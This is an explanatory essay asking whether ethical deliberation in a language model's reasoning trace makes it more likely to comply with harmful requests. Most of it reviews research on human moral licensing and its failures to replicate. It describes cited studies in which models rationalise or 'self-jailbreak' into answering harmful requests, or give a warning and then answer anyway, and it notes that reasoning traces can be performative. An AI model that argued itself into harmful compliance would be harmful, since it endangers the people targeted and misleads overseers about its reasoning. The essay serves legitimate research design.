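# Does ethical-sounding deliberation license harmful outputs in language models?

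## What is moral licensing, and what would it mean for a language model?

Moral licensing is an effect in which people behave worse after a good act than they would have without it. Social psychologists have reported it since the early 2000s. For example, someone who gives blood at lunchtime might keep the extra change a cashier hands them that afternoon, when they would ordinarily have returned it. Moral consistency is the opposite pattern, in which a good act makes further good conduct more likely. Whether moral licensing is real is in doubt. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) reran one of the founding experiments and found an effect near zero in one version and a reversed effect in the other.

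A similar question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many of them now write out their reasoning before they reply, and some of that reasoning reads like ethics. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner knowing. The model writes a paragraph about privacy, about how stalkers and controlling partners use this kind of access, and about the partner's right to be asked. Then it gives the instructions. The licensing hypothesis is that writing the paragraph made the model more likely to give them. The paragraph could also have had no effect, or it could have lowered the odds of an answer without preventing one.

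### Worse than what?

A single case cannot show which of these happened, because licensing is defined by a comparison. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard experiment. Some participants do, recall or imagine something good while a control group does not, and then everyone faces a moral choice. Licensing can appear as an increase in bad behaviour, such as cheating, or a decrease in good behaviour, such as giving to charity. The control group has to be neutral. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024), a presentation on a large replication project, uses the same criterion.

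*Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes an older study in which Israeli seventh graders read about other children who were tempted to do something like shoplifting. The seventh graders were more willing to allow this from a well-behaved child than from a badly behaved one. The whole difference could have been a penalty on the bad child rather than a licence for the good one, because they were not significantly more willing to allow it from the good child than from one with a mixed record.

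### Credits and credentials

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports the best-known demonstration. In one experiment, 132 Princeton undergraduates chose among five applicants for a consulting job. Four were white men. The fifth was plainly the strongest, and was a white woman or an African American man for some students and a white man for the rest. Over 83% of the students chose the strongest applicant. They then imagined filling a second job, either in sales in the cement trade or on a small-town police force whose officers told racist jokes. They rated whether the sales job better suited a man or a woman, or whether the police job better suited a white or a black person. Students whose strongest applicant had been a woman or an African American man favored a man or a white person more, with an average rating of 4.8 compared with 4.4 for the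 other students, on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle.

Monin and Miller explained this by moral credentials, the idea that a good act changes how people interpret a later, questionable act, so that it looks less bad. A student who has just hired a black applicant can say that the police job suits a white officer and attribute the answer to the hostility at the station. Without the earlier hire, the same answer might look like prejudice, both to the student and to others.

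In the rival account, moral credits, good acts build up a balance that later bad acts draw down, but the bad acts still count as bad. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a traveller who buys carbon offsets before a flight. The traveller knows that the plane burns as much fuel as ever, but feels entitled to fly because the offsets have made up for it.

Merritt and colleagues proposed two ways to tell the credits and credentials accounts apart. One is to ask people how wrong the second act is. If licensing works through credits, people with a licence should judge the act as harshly as anyone else would, whereas if it works through credentials, they should judge it less harshly. The other is to let people keep misbehaving. Credits should eventually run out, but a credential should cover any number of later acts as long as each could have an innocent explanation. They suspected that both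 processes are real, with credentials working mostly within one area of conduct and credits across areas.

Other experiments have studied how people stay consistent with their earlier acts. In the best known, the foot-in-the-door studies, people who agree to a small request, such as a short telephone survey, become more willing to agree to a large one, such as a two-hour inspection of their home. Monin and Miller tried to reconcile this research with moral licensing. They reasoned that refusing the large request would undermine the meaning of having agreed to the small one, so people feel bound to agree again. In their own experiments, the earlier act changes how the later one is interpreted, which leaves people freer to do it. They predicted that the more unmistakably prejudiced the second act was, the more an earlier good act would constrain it.

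Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a company executive's misconduct less severely when he had a good record, unless the misconduct was both blatant and in the same area as the record, which made him look like a hypocrite. Ferguson and colleagues note that current versions of the credits account include the same exception. A model that writes about the dangers of covert access and then explains how to get it has stayed on one subject, and if the request is bad enough, the transgression is also blatant. If the human theories carried over to language models, we would therefore expect little licensing on flagrant requests and more on requests that could be innocent, which is awkward for the hypothesis.

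### Two proposed motives

Psychologists disagree about whether moral licensing protects a person's self-image or their reputation. Someone who has already acted decently may feel that a lapse doesn't make them a bad person, or may expect people who saw the earlier behaviour to judge the lapse gently.

Monin and Miller tested this by bringing in a second experimenter who, as far as the students knew, would never see their first hiring choice. The students leaned towards a white police officer about as much in front of the second experimenter (4.8) as in front of the original one (4.9), compared with 4.2 for students who had never had the chance to pick a black applicant. Monin and Miller concluded that self-image explains at least part of the effect. But the experiment had only 30 participants across three conditions, so it is weak evidence for a mechanism.

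However, the later paper *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. The licensing effect was about half a standard deviation when other people could observe the participants and essentially zero when nobody could. Rotella and colleagues take this as support for the reputation motive and call the evidence on self-image inconclusive.

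### How a reasoning trace could affect an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the user's request and everything it has written so far. A reasoning model is trained to write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it answers. The answer then depends on the trace as well as the request. A paragraph about stalkers in the trace can therefore change how likely the answer is to begin with "I can't help with that" rather than "First, open the settings", but this mechanism alone doesn't determine which opening becomes more likely.

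*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives direct evidence that reasoning traces can affect whether a model refuses. Its experiment split traces into sentences and restarted the model from different points, starting with the request alone and adding one sentence of the trace at a time. The model wrote ten new continuations from each point, and an automatic grader scored how harmful they were. Comparing the scores identifies the sentences after which the outcome changes. The experiment used requests for which different traces had led to different outcomes, so it doesn't measure how common such requests are.

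Other work suggests that a reasoning trace may not show where the model makes its decision. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of reasoning in AI agents, cites research in which the answer could sometimes be decoded before the reasoning began. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the researchers cut traces short at steps they had classed as confabulated. These cuts were more likely than cuts at matched control steps to leave the final answer as accurate as before or improve it, which suggests that many such steps came after the model had settled on its answer. Those tasks didn't involve ethics, but a model might likewise write its paragraph of concern when it is already almost certain to give the harmful instructions.

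### The hypothesis as a comparison

The hypothesis needs a form that separates these possibilities. Ethical deliberation will mean text in which a model weighs harms, duties or values, whatever its effect on the answer. Harmful compliance will mean giving substantive help with a request that the model should have refused. Then:

**licensing effect = P(harmful compliance | ethical deliberation inserted) − P(harmful compliance | comparable neutral text inserted)**

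P stands for probability, and the bar means "given that". A positive value is licensing-like and a negative value is consistency-like.

The word "inserted" matters because models presumably write more about harm when a request looks harmful, and they also refuse such requests more often. If experimenters only collected traces and compared those that contain moral concern with those that don't, they would be comparing different requests. They can avoid this problem by inserting the text themselves and using the same requests in both conditions.

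In an invented example, an experimenter takes 200 requests that a model should refuse and runs each of them twice. The trace opens with a hundred words weighing the harm the request could do in one run, and with a hundred words of plain description on the same subject in the other. The model then finishes the trace and answers. It complies harmfully with 36 requests after the ethical opening (18%) and 24 after the neutral one (12%), so the licensing effect is 0.18 − 0.12 = +0.06, or six percentage points. If the ethical opening had led to 16 harmful answers (8%), the effect would have been −0.04.

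A six-point difference on 200 requests is weak evidence, though. Treating the two sets of runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +13 points. Narrowing it to between 4 and 8 would take roughly ten times as many requests, at the same rates.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose the same model, with no text inserted, complied with 40 of the 200 requests (20%). The ethical opening would then appear to reduce compliance slightly, and the six-point gap would mean that neutral text reduces it more. Someone deciding whether to make a model deliberate would care about the comparison with no inserted text. The comparison with neutral text isolates the effect of the ethical content from the effect of writing any paragraph, and it is closer to the control condition in the human experiments.

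Choosing a strong candidate for a consulting job, as in those experiments, gives nobody a reason to favour one race for a police job, but a paragraph about stalking contains reasons to refuse the request about the partner's phone. If the model acts on those reasons, the effect will be negative even if the model isn't trying to be consistent. The formula measures the net effect, so a value near zero could result from a licensing effect and a good argument cancelling out.

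### Hypocrisy, rationalisation and unnoticed harm

Three other things look like licensing in a transcript, and hypocrisy is the easiest to mistake for it. *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) studies hypocrisy as a misalignment between words and deeds that can draw condemnation, and the philosophical essay *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* states its definition in its title. Both describe a mismatch between the values someone expresses and what they do, which can be seen in a single episode. Identifying licensing requires a comparison with what the person or model would have done without the earlier moral words or act. A model that deplores spying and then explains how to spy shows the mismatch, but its licensing effect is zero if it would have explained just as often after a neutral paragraph. Conversely, a person who cheats at a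 game after buying green products may be licensing without contradicting anything they ever professed. *Moral inconsistency* (Effron and Helgason, 2023) accordingly separates the question of how people come to feel licensed from the question of when others tolerate a failure to practise what one preaches.

Rationalisation is an argument that a particular act is acceptable. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) documents it in models further trained on harmless material such as mathematics or code. When given a harmful request, these models would list possible benefits of helping or speculate about legal exceptions for something illegal, and such sentences coincided with the model internally representing the request as less harmful. This is close to the credentials account, since both make the act look less bad, but a rationalisation relies on real or made-up facts about the request ("the user may be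 a security researcher"), whereas a credential is a fact about the one who acts. A clean test of licensing would therefore insert deliberation that contains no argument for complying. If compliance rose only when the text included excuses, the excuses would be a more likely cause than licensing.

A model may also give harmful help because it never registered the harm. Licensing is an unlikely explanation in that case, because the model did no moral reasoning that could license the help. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this failure from "self-jailbreak", in which a model recognises that a request is harmful and then argues itself into answering, without an attacker supplying the argument. In one variety, "warn but answer", the model treats a disclaimer as enough to deal with the harm and gives the content anyway. So some models do voice concern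 and then comply. But this behaviour is compatible with a licensing effect of any size or direction. The effect could even be strongly negative, because the same model might have helped more often if it had never raised the concern.

The formula contains no term for a self-image, a guilty conscience or a wish to be well thought of. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, take the same approach in a related experiment. They call a model's behaviour "licensing-like" based only on how its choice probabilities change when a history of good deeds replaces a neutral one. (They track the probability of the good choice, so their licensing-like values are negative.) A model could show a positive, licensing-like effect without keeping track of moral credit or having feelings. For example, its training text might often have put a caveat before the thing it warned about, so that writing the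 caveat makes that thing more likely to come next.

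## Does moral licensing replicate in people?

The idea that a model might license itself by writing about ethics is an analogy with people, so the serious doubts about the human effect apply to it too. Most large replications of the original experiments have found no licensing, one has found a small effect in the predicted direction, and one has found moral consistency in half of its design. Licensing may still occur in people who know they are being watched, but the experiments supporting this are few and small.

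Psychologists report most of these results as standardised effect sizes, which are the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. They are written d, or g when corrected for small samples. Here a positive value means licensing. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.3 means that a randomly chosen person who has done the good deed behaves worse than a randomly chosen control about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At d = 0.87, the figure is 73%.

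### The founding experiments

In their first experiment, Monin and Miller gave Princeton students a chance to reject sexism before asking them a question whose answer might seem sexist. One group of 60 marked five statements about "most women" as right or wrong, including "Most women are not really smart", and another 59 students marked the same statements about "some women". Claims about most women are easier to reject, and the "most" group rejected 4.15 on average, compared with 2.49 in the "some" group. A further 81 students saw no statements.

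Everyone then answered the question about the cement sales job, where 4 was neutral. The "most" group favoured a man most, averaging 4.8, compared with 4.3 for the "some" group and 4.5 for the students who had seen no statements. The whole difference came from the men, who averaged 5.1, 4.4 and 4.6 in the three groups, while the women averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in every group. Monin and Miller had not predicted this difference between the sexes. They later suggested that the statements had insulted the women instead of making them feel secure, and some of the women had complained.

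An obvious rival explanation was that reading crude sexism makes milder sexism feel more acceptable. To test this, Monin and Miller asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. Reading the statements this way had no effect on the men's answers about the job. This is a good control because it separates reading a moral claim from taking a stand on it.

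In the second experiment, a hiring choice replaced the insulting statements. Students chose a consultant before answering the question about the cement or police job. This time men and women showed the effect equally. When Monin and Miller dropped the 22 students who had passed over the strongest applicant, the gap between the experimental groups widened slightly, to 4.9 versus 4.3.

Xiao and colleagues calculate an effect of d = 0.44 for the full sample, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.79, a range that runs from a trivial effect to a large one. Monin and Miller also conceded that hiring the best candidate is very weak evidence about anyone's prejudices. They interpreted the result to mean that people draw generous conclusions about themselves from slight evidence. A sceptic could instead take the weakness of the evidence as a reason to doubt that the first task gave anyone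 a credential.

Other researchers soon reported licensing in areas other than prejudice. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, had people write a story about themselves using words for either good or bad traits, and then asked them to donate to charity. Those who wrote about good traits gave a fifth as much as those who wrote about bad traits. Neither group was neutral, so this difference doesn't measure licensing alone. Writing about being greedy or disloyal may have made people give more, a response psychologists call moral cleansing.

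A third group in that study wrote with neutral words such as "book" and "keys", and the comparison with this group is the one that matters. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, calculate the effect as d = 0.62. With only 14 to 17 people in each group, the confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 1.35, so the original data could not rule out an effect of zero.

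In *Do Green Products Make Us Better People?*, Mazar and Zhong (2010) found that people who had only seen green products in an online shop behaved more altruistically afterwards than people who had seen conventional ones. But people who had bought green products shared less and were more likely to cheat and steal than people who had bought conventional ones. The 81 participants in the cheating experiment could lie about their performance on a task to earn more, and could also take money that wasn't theirs.

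### Repeating them with more people

The result most favorable to licensing comes from Many Labs 3, a project in which many research groups ran the same set of experiments. It repeated the experiment with "most women" and "some women" and found d = 0.14, with similar effects for men and women. In the original, the effects differed, at 0.87 for men and 0.10 for women according to Xiao and colleagues. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, count 3,134 participants in the replication and round its effect to 0.15. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is roughly 0.07 either way, so the effect is probably not zero, but it is about a sixth of the original effect in men.

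Even this success compares people who rejected most of the statements with people who had probably just agreed that some women are not very smart, or need a man to protect them. The second group may have felt exposed and answered the next question more carefully. The original experiment could check for this because some students saw no statements. The men among them scored 4.6, nearer to the "some" group than to the "most" group, which suggests licensing more than caution. But with an effect as small as 0.14, a little extra caution in the comparison group could account for much of it.

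Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the work on self-description three times. Their participants copied out nine words, thought about each for several seconds and wrote a story about themselves using all of them. In the first study, 105 Dutch students then said how much they would pledge to a charity. In the second, 150 students imagined managing a factory and chose how much of the time to run a costly pollution filter. Neither study found a significant difference between groups, but no group had more than 52 people. The third study, which put both questions to 940 Americans online, therefore provides most of the evidence.

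In that third study, people who wrote about their good traits pledged about as much as people who wrote with neutral words, while those who wrote about their bad traits pledged more than either group. Without the neutral group, the difference between good and bad traits would have looked like a successful replication. The three groups did not differ on the filter question. Pooling the replications with the two original experiments gives d = 0.07 for licensing, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

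A reasonable complaint about these studies is that between 44% and 56% of participants ignored the instructions, either writing about someone else or using the words to deny having the trait. In the two student studies, however, the null result remained when the researchers limited the good-trait group to people who had written about their own good traits, though this left fairly few people (28 in the first study). The complaint may apply equally to the original experiments, which used the same task.

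Urban, Bahník and Kohlová tested the green-shopping result with 1,274 people. Some of their studies followed Mazar and Zhong's procedure very closely, and others tested the idea differently. Xiao and colleagues report that buying green products did not make these participants more likely to cheat.

### Hiring a consultant again

Xiao and colleagues repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment as a registered report, meaning the paper passed peer review before they collected any data, so a null result could not prevent publication. They recruited 1,059 Americans online and kept 932 after exclusions they had specified in advance. They left the hiring task, the cement company and the police force nearly unchanged.

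On the police question, the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on whom the analysis included. On the cement question, it was between −0.50 and −0.38, meaning that people who had just hired a woman leaned towards a man less than people who had hired a white man. This moral consistency effect was about as large as the licensing effect in the original study.

Xiao and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25, which they calculated would take 169 people per group. The correct number is about 337. The error matters little for the main test, because the conditions that repeated the original design had roughly 310 people per group once the two questions were pooled. But the results differed between the two questions, so each has to be considered separately, with about 155 people per group and only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect that size. The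 interval for the police question runs from −0.14 to 0.30, which excludes the original 0.44 but not an effect like the one in Many Labs 3.

Participants who received no credential in Xiao and colleagues' study showed more bias than the original control group. They averaged 4.59 in favour of a white officer and 5.06 in favour of a man, while the original group averaged 4.4 across both questions. This counts against the idea that Americans have become less prejudiced since 2001, leaving no bias to license.

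Participants also saw the hiring choice as a moral one. At the end of the survey, those whose strongest applicant was a woman said that someone who hired her was less likely to be sexist than someone who hired one of the men. They may have made this connection only because the survey asked about it.

One of the paper's reviewers offered another explanation. Students in 2001 may have felt that they were hiring the best candidate despite her sex, whereas people now may worry that they seem to be hiring her because of it. Since favouring a candidate for her identity has become controversial, they might then insist on neutrality in the next question. Xiao and colleagues had no data to test this. If this explanation is right, the same act can have a licensing effect in one decade and the opposite effect in another, and nobody could predict which without knowing what the act meant to the people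 doing it.

### How publication bias inflates an average

A single replication can fail by chance, so researchers also pool results from many studies. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones.

That comes to about 81 people per study, or 40 in each of two groups. If the true effect were 0.31, a study of that size would have roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching statistical significance. Most such studies should therefore find no significant effect, so if most results in the literature are significant, some nonsignificant ones are probably missing.

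Leaving out failed studies inflates the average effect. Suppose licensing doesn't exist and a hundred laboratories each test it with 20 people per group. Two or three will get a significant licensing result by chance, each with an effect of at least 0.64, because nothing smaller is significant with so few people. If journals print only these results, readers will see a large effect where there is none. A laboratory with 500 people per group can reach significance with an effect of only 0.12. So when journals prefer positive results, small published studies report larger effects than big ones.

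Data errors can also inflate an average. A second meta-analysis, by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch in 2017, covered 106 studies and reported d = 0.32. Kuper and Bott checked its data and found that it had counted Mazar and Zhong's cheating experiment twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5. The true value was about 0.53. Mazar and Zhong had labeled their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average, as standard deviations, which measure the spread of individual scores. With 40 people in a group, the standard error is about six times smaller than the standard deviation, so dividing by it makes an effect look six times larger. After correcting such errors and merging results from the same participants, Kuper and Bott had 76 effects averaging 0.27.

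They then corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first, PET-PEESE, plots each study's effect against its standard error, which is larger for smaller studies, and fits a straight line. The line's value at a standard error of zero estimates the effect an infinitely large study would find. Here that value was d = −0.05 and the slope was 1.36, so the line predicts an effect of about 0.38 from a study with 20 people per group and about 0.06 from one with 300 per group.

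The other method, a three-parameter selection model, accounts for publication bias directly rather than through that slope. It assumes that significant results are more likely to be published by a constant factor, and estimates that factor together with the average effect and the real variation between studies. The corrected effect was 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

The two methods give different results because each can correct for something that isn't bias, or miss some of the bias. PET-PEESE treats any link between small samples and large effects as bias, so it would overcorrect if researchers recruited fewer people because they had good reason to expect a large effect. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened, since nobody knew in advance which licensing effects would be large.

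The selection model's estimate depends on the filter's threshold. Kuper and Bott used the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but licensing papers have sometimes counted results with p-values just above that as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to allow for this, the estimated effect size fell to 0.05 or lower. They chose this check after seeing the disagreement, so it is suggestive at best.

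For the 40 North American studies, the estimated effect depends on the method used to correct for publication bias. PET-PEESE gives −0.13 and the selection model gives 0.31, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. Across all 76 effects, the intervals overlap between 0.06 and 0.16. The Many Labs 3 result lies in that range, and it needs no such correction because it came from one very large study. I would not put much weight on this agreement because the intervals are so wide, but an average effect much above 0.2 now looks unlikely.

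 The 2024 meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues arrived at a similar figure, g = 0.11.

### Does being watched make the difference?

Rotella and colleagues proposed that the failures occurred because psychologists now run most of these experiments online instead of in person, and nobody sees what an online participant does. If licensing depends on concern for reputation, it should be weaker in private. Their meta-analysis covers 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, and 67 of the effects come from unpublished work. Without correction, the average effect is 0.21 overall, 0.26 in published studies and 0.02 in unpublished ones.

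Two coders judged how visible participants had been in each experiment. Participants counted as unobserved if they were alone at a computer, partly observed if they were in a shared laboratory or classroom, and explicitly observed if they answered directly to the experimenter. The coders agreed closely. They knew the hypothesis but did not handle the statistical results, so they were less likely to have sorted studies to fit the hypothesis.

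| Observation | Effects | People | Uncorrected g | Corrected g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The corrected figures come from robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages the results of 36 models instead of relying on a single correction for publication bias. The models cover every combination of whether the effect is real, whether its true size varies between studies, and which of eight corrections for publication bias is applied, if any. Models that fit the data better get more weight. The method's weakness is that it treats effects from the same experiment as independent. The uncorrected figures come from a model that accounts for this dependence but ignores publication bias.

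The method also produces a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For explicit observation it is 9.14, or about nine to one in favour of licensing. For no observation, the paper's summary table and abstract give 0.11, which is moderate evidence against an effect, but its results section gives 0.36, which is weak evidence against one. The results section also gives a corrected effect of −0.02 instead of −0.01.

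The table also puts the probability of an effect without observation at 26%. The method starts from even odds, so a Bayes factor of 0.36 gives 26%, whereas 0.11 would give about 10%. The correct Bayes factor may therefore be 0.36, which is weaker evidence against an effect. The corrected effect for the whole literature also differs, at −0.08 in the text and −0.02 in the table. The figures for the observed group are consistent throughout, so the contrast with that group still holds, but the case against licensing in private is weaker than the abstract suggests.

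A larger problem with the observed group is its small size. Its 11 effects come from 546 people, or about 50 per effect. With 25 people in each of two groups, only an effect of about 0.57 or more reaches significance. If journals had filtered studies this small for significance, the average effect would be large whatever the true effect was. The correction is meant to adjust for that filtering, but 11 effects are too few to do so precisely. The interval around the corrected 0.51 runs from 0.00 to 0.79, and when Rotella and colleagues varied the method's starting assumptions, the estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.47.

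Rotella and colleagues reply that the 11 effects are consistent with one another and that the pattern holds in several other analyses, including one in which explicit observation still predicted larger effects after they controlled for publication status and whether the study took place online. They also found larger effects in person (0.30) than online (0.09), before any correction for bias. But these comparisons are between experiments that differ in many ways, and the presence of an observer was not randomly assigned. The students in the two Dutch replications came to a laboratory, worked at separate desks or in cubicles, and showed no licensing. That result fits the reputation account, since nobody was watching them, but it also fits the view that there was no licensing effect to detect.

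Xiao and colleagues measured how much each participant generally cared about reputation. If a credential works by relieving worry about reputation, it should have the largest effect on the people who worry most, but they did not find this. They caution that generally caring about reputation is different from having someone in the room, and their study ran online.

Rotella and colleagues also tested a prediction that Monin and Miller's credentials account depends on, that people license themselves more readily when the second act can be interpreted as innocent. The uncorrected effect was 0.27 for highly ambiguous acts and 0.18 for acts with little or no ambiguity, a difference that chance could easily explain. Coders may judge ambiguity differently from participants, so this result doesn't refute the account, but it does weaken the support for it.

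### A random sample of the literature

Donnelly and 25 collaborators randomly selected moral licensing studies to replicate, because replicators tend to choose famous studies, which may be unusually fragile. They started from 224 articles connected to an earlier meta-analysis and review, and kept experiments that tried to induce licensing and could run online, which left about 110 studies from 53 papers. Doctoral students each repeated one randomly drawn study, and a second student checked the work. They registered their methods in advance and aimed for two and a half times the original number of participants.

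The sample yielded 25 findings. Of the original results, 73% had shown licensing, 4% consistency and 24% neither. In the replications, 2 findings (8%) showed licensing, 5 (20%) consistency and 18 (72%) neither. One of the two licensing results was only marginally significant.

Chance could easily have produced the licensing results. If no good deed in the sample had any effect, each test would still have about a 2.5% chance of a false positive for licensing, and 25 tests would produce at least one about half the time. Five consistency results are harder to attribute to chance, although two come from the same paper. All five concern charitable giving and care for the environment, where one good act might remind people of what they value.

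The median original study had a 59% chance of detecting the effect it reported, but only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size its replication found. Donnelly acknowledges that some effects may be real but much smaller than originally reported. The replication found an effect in the same direction as the original in 16 of 25 cases (64%), but chance alone would produce at least that many matches about one time in nine.

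Every replication in this project ran online. If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing should disappear in that setting, so the project is not evidence against licensing in front of an audience. It is strong evidence against the many papers that reported licensing without an audience.

### What a cautious reader can still believe

The experiments test whether doing good makes people in general behave worse than they otherwise would. For people acting in private, the evidence now favours an average effect near zero, though a small effect in either direction remains possible. It is still reasonable to believe the weaker claim that some people sometimes excuse a lapse by pointing to a good deed.

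An average near zero could hide real effects that cancel out. Mullen and Monin, in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), argue that people tend towards consistency when they think abstractly about how a good act connects to their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. Rotella and colleagues did find that results vary more between studies than chance would explain. But when a theory is compatible with both outcomes, evidence supports it only if it correctly predicts which one will occur, and Donnelly describes the conditions that determine this as not well understood.

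The human evidence therefore gives no strong reason to expect licensing rather than consistency in language models. It also suggests that experiments on models should be designed to detect a small effect. By a standard conversion, an effect the size of the one in Many Labs 3 would raise the rate of harmful compliance from 12% to about 15%. Detecting that difference reliably would take around 2,000 requests in each condition, ten times as many as in the invented experiment described earlier.

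Moral licensing may still occur when someone is watching, and a direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could randomly assign people to do a good deed or a neutral task, and randomly assign half of each group to have the same person watch both that task and the moral choice that follows. If the effect is about 0.5 when someone is watching and zero when nobody is, about 650 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. That is only about a hundred more people than in all the explicitly observed experiments combined.

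## Do moral thoughts and words license people the way good deeds are said to?

Experiments in which people only thought, wrote or spoke about morality give little reason to expect that moral words lead to worse conduct. A model that writes a paragraph about stalkers in its reasoning trace has not protected anyone, so these experiments are a better guide to the paragraph's effect than those in which people did good deeds, such as buying green products or hiring a black applicant.

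Merritt and colleagues argued in 2010 that people could license themselves without doing anything good. They describe an experiment in which Khan and Dhar paid participants $2 to imagine various activities, then invited them to give some of the money to charity. Those who had imagined agreeing to help another student for a few hours gave less than those who had imagined nothing generous. In a study by Effron, Cameron and Monin, Obama supporters who had the chance to endorse him just before the 2008 election then said a police job suited a white officer better. Endorsing John Kerry, a white Democrat, had no such effect, and neither did identifying Obama as the younger of two candidates. If this carried over to models, writing a sentence such as "I care about this person's privacy" might make a model more willing to help violate that privacy.

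Tanner and Carlson asked people how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world, and then in the real one. These people gave much lower real-world estimates than people who were asked only about the real world. Merritt and colleagues count this as licensing, but nobody in the study behaved worse. Stating their ideals first may have let people answer the real-world question more accurately.

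### Writing, remembering, imagining and intending

Rotella and colleagues sorted 119 of the effects in their meta-analysis by what participants did before the moral choice. Positive values mean licensing.

| What participants did | Effects | People | Uncorrected g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote about moral words | 22 | 4,334 | 0.01 | −0.17 to 0.18 |
| Recalled a good deed | 30 | 4,463 | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 |
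| Imagined a good deed | 20 | 1,781 | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| Did a good deed | 42 | 7,866 | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.38 |
| Stated a good intention | 5 | 553 | 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.92 |

Writing is the closest match to a reasoning trace, and its average effect is almost exactly zero. But the differences between the types were not significant (the paper gives p = 0.149 in one place and 0.079 in another), so the ranking may be due to chance. The gap between writing and doing would probably be significant if tested alone, but five types make ten pairs, and at least one pair is likely to show a large gap by chance.

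None of the figures in the table is corrected for publication bias, which seems to account for most of the average effect in this literature, so most of them are probably too high. Stated intentions have the largest effect and by far the fewest studies, a pattern that selective publication tends to produce.

The writing studies averaged about 200 people per effect, compared with 90 for the studies of imagined deeds, so their results are less likely to be inflated. They probably include the three large attempts to repeat the story-writing experiment, none of which found licensing. Writing may therefore show the smallest effect because researchers have tested it more thoroughly, and the effects for the other types might also shrink with similar testing.

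In the original story-writing experiment, some participants wrote about someone else. Merritt and colleagues report that good and bad traits then made no difference to donations, and they took this as evidence that licensing involves the self and not just moral vocabulary. This comparison is weak evidence because the main effect failed to replicate, but it clarifies what the theory predicts. A trace about a partner's right to privacy shouldn't license anything, because it describes somebody else's interests. A trace in which the model describes itself as careful and caring would be a better candidate.

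### Abstract and concrete memories

Studies that ask people to recall their good deeds have found opposite effects. Merritt and colleagues cite work by Jordan, Mullen and Murnighan in which people who described a time they had acted morally reported weaker intentions to help others than a control group did. But in *Doing Good Leads to More Good*, Young, Chakroff and Tom (2012) found that people who recalled their good deeds gave nearly twice as much to charity as people who recalled bad deeds or a neutral topic, recent conversations. Because the good-deeds group gave more than the neutral group, this is moral consistency rather than licensing.

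Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, tested the contrast that Mullen and Monin later drew between concrete and abstract thinking. Recalling the details of helping a neighbour move last week, for example, might make people feel they had already met an obligation. In the first study, people who recalled recent behaviour compensated for it, acting less generously after a moral memory than after an immoral one. People who recalled behaviour from the distant past, presumably more abstractly, did the reverse. In a third study, people were told to recall their actions either concretely or abstractly, and their willingness to donate real money followed the same pattern.

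Martuza and Kim (2024), in *Does Conceptual Abstraction Moderate Whether Past Moral Deeds Motivate Consistency or Compensatory Behavior?*, ran a registered replication of Conway and Peetz and found no compensation, only moral consistency after good deeds. One failed replication doesn't settle the matter, but it removes the licensing half of the pattern that the theory was meant to explain.

### Rules and outcomes

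Cornelissen, Bashshur and colleagues (2013), in *Rules or Consequences?*, proposed a different condition. People who judge acts by their outcomes can offset a selfish act tomorrow with a good one today. People who judge by rules can't do this as easily, because part of following a rule is following it every time. Outcome-based thinking should therefore lead people to follow good acts with bad ones and bad acts with good ones, while rule-based thinking should keep their behavior consistent.

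Their first study grouped 86 students by their answers to the trolley dilemma, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The 48 who approved of diverting it counted as outcome-based and the other 38 as rule-based. Each student then recalled something ethical or unethical they had recently done and decided how many of ten coins to give another participant. Outcome-based students gave an average of 2.4 coins after recalling a good deed and 3.7 after a bad one. Rule-based students gave 3.2 after a good deed and 1.8 after a bad one.

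Two further studies induced the mindset instead of measuring it. Students recalled a deed that was right or wrong because of either its effect on other people or a rule it followed or broke. The same reversal appeared in coin-sharing among 107 students and in cheating among 135, who earned money for each number puzzle they said they had solved. Students thinking about outcomes overclaimed by 1.7 puzzles after recalling a good deed and 0.7 after a bad one. Those thinking about rules overclaimed by 1.0 after a good deed and 2.2 after a bad one.

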